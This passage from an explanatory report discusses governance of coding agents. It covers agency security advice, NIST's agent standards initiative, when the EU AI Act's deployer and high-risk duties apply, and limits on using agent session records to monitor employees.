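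The most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. Many companies already give coding agents a developer's permissions, which is broader access than this advice allows. The agencies list more than 100 practices but don't rank them or measure how much each one helps. A company with limited staff could reasonably begin with separate identities, logs that agents can't alter and a stop procedure it has practised, because it will need all three in almost any incident.

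### NIST's unfinished standards

The guidance also describes the relevant standards as immature. In the US, NIST is trying to develop them through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* aims to help industry create technical standards and open protocols that let agents act securely for their users and work with one another. NIST's work includes holding technical meetings and identifying gaps in existing standards.

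NIST began the initiative in early 2026 by collecting views. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), comments on securing agents were due by 9 March and comments on a paper about agent identity by 2 April. NIST also planned listening sessions on obstacles to adopting AI, including in finance. The practical guide on agent identity was still unpublished in November. Companies that need rules for agent accounts now will have to write their own and may have to revise them later. Keeping an agent's identity separate from its user's should make that revision easier.

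### When does the EU AI Act apply?

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main duties for companies that use AI, which it calls deployers, cover only high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, which reproduces the relevant text, a deployer of such a system has to:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk as the Act defines it
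- keep the logs that the system generates automatically for at least six months, to the extent that the deployer controls them and unless other law provides otherwise
- inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system at the workplace.

These duties don't apply yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendments that postponed them. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

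A high-risk system already on the market or in use before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Agents change often, so buying one early may not keep it exempt.

Most coding agents probably fall outside the high-risk rules. Annex III covers specific uses in eight areas, including employment, education and critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe this list as exhaustive and base the classification on the provider's intended purpose. Fixing a rounding test in invoicing code isn't one of the listed uses. Running the agent overnight doesn't make it high-risk, because under the draft the degree of human involvement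 doesn't affect whether a use is on the list.

The answer changes if the company uses an agent for something on the list, such as ranking job applicants. Under the draft, linked agents that jointly serve a high-risk purpose are assessed together, so a company can't avoid the rules by having one agent score applicants and another make the shortlist. A company that turns a general-purpose agent into a high-risk system may also take on the more extensive duties of a provider.

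The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI aren't binding. The Commission accepted comments until 23 July 2026 and expected to finish the guidelines by the end of the year, according to *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026).

Companies that use coding agents, like deployers of any AI system, must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge needed to use AI properly. The amended Act doesn't require them to guarantee a particular level of literacy. For developers who leave agents running overnight, useful training would cover what the agent can access, which settings they must not change and whom to call when something goes wrong.

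### Limits on monitoring employees

The software that reviews an agent's sessions may be more likely to count as high-risk than the agent itself. The high-risk list in Annex III includes AI intended to monitor or evaluate workers' performance or behaviour, and session records contain evidence of both. The European Commission's draft excludes systems that a company uses exclusively to protect property and company assets, so a detector that looks only for leaked keys and harmful commands would probably be excluded.

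It could lose that exclusion if managers started using the same records to compare developers. The draft counts the number of completed tasks and compliance with workplace rules as things an employer might evaluate. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, but the law firm Faegre Drinker notes that this exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people, for example by automatically assessing their reliability or behaviour at work. A security team should therefore restrict who can search the records and for what purpose. A written promise not to use them in performance reviews is weaker protection if every manager has access.

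Monitoring outside the Act's high-risk list must still comply with EU data protection law, and national employment law may add requirements such as consulting worker representatives. The six-month minimum for keeping logs applies only to high-risk systems, and data protection law can require a different period, so the minimum isn't a general permission to keep employees' conversations. A company that keeps session records for a year or more, as Uber does, needs a reason to keep them that long. Keeping commands and approvals is easier to justify than keeping private conversations.
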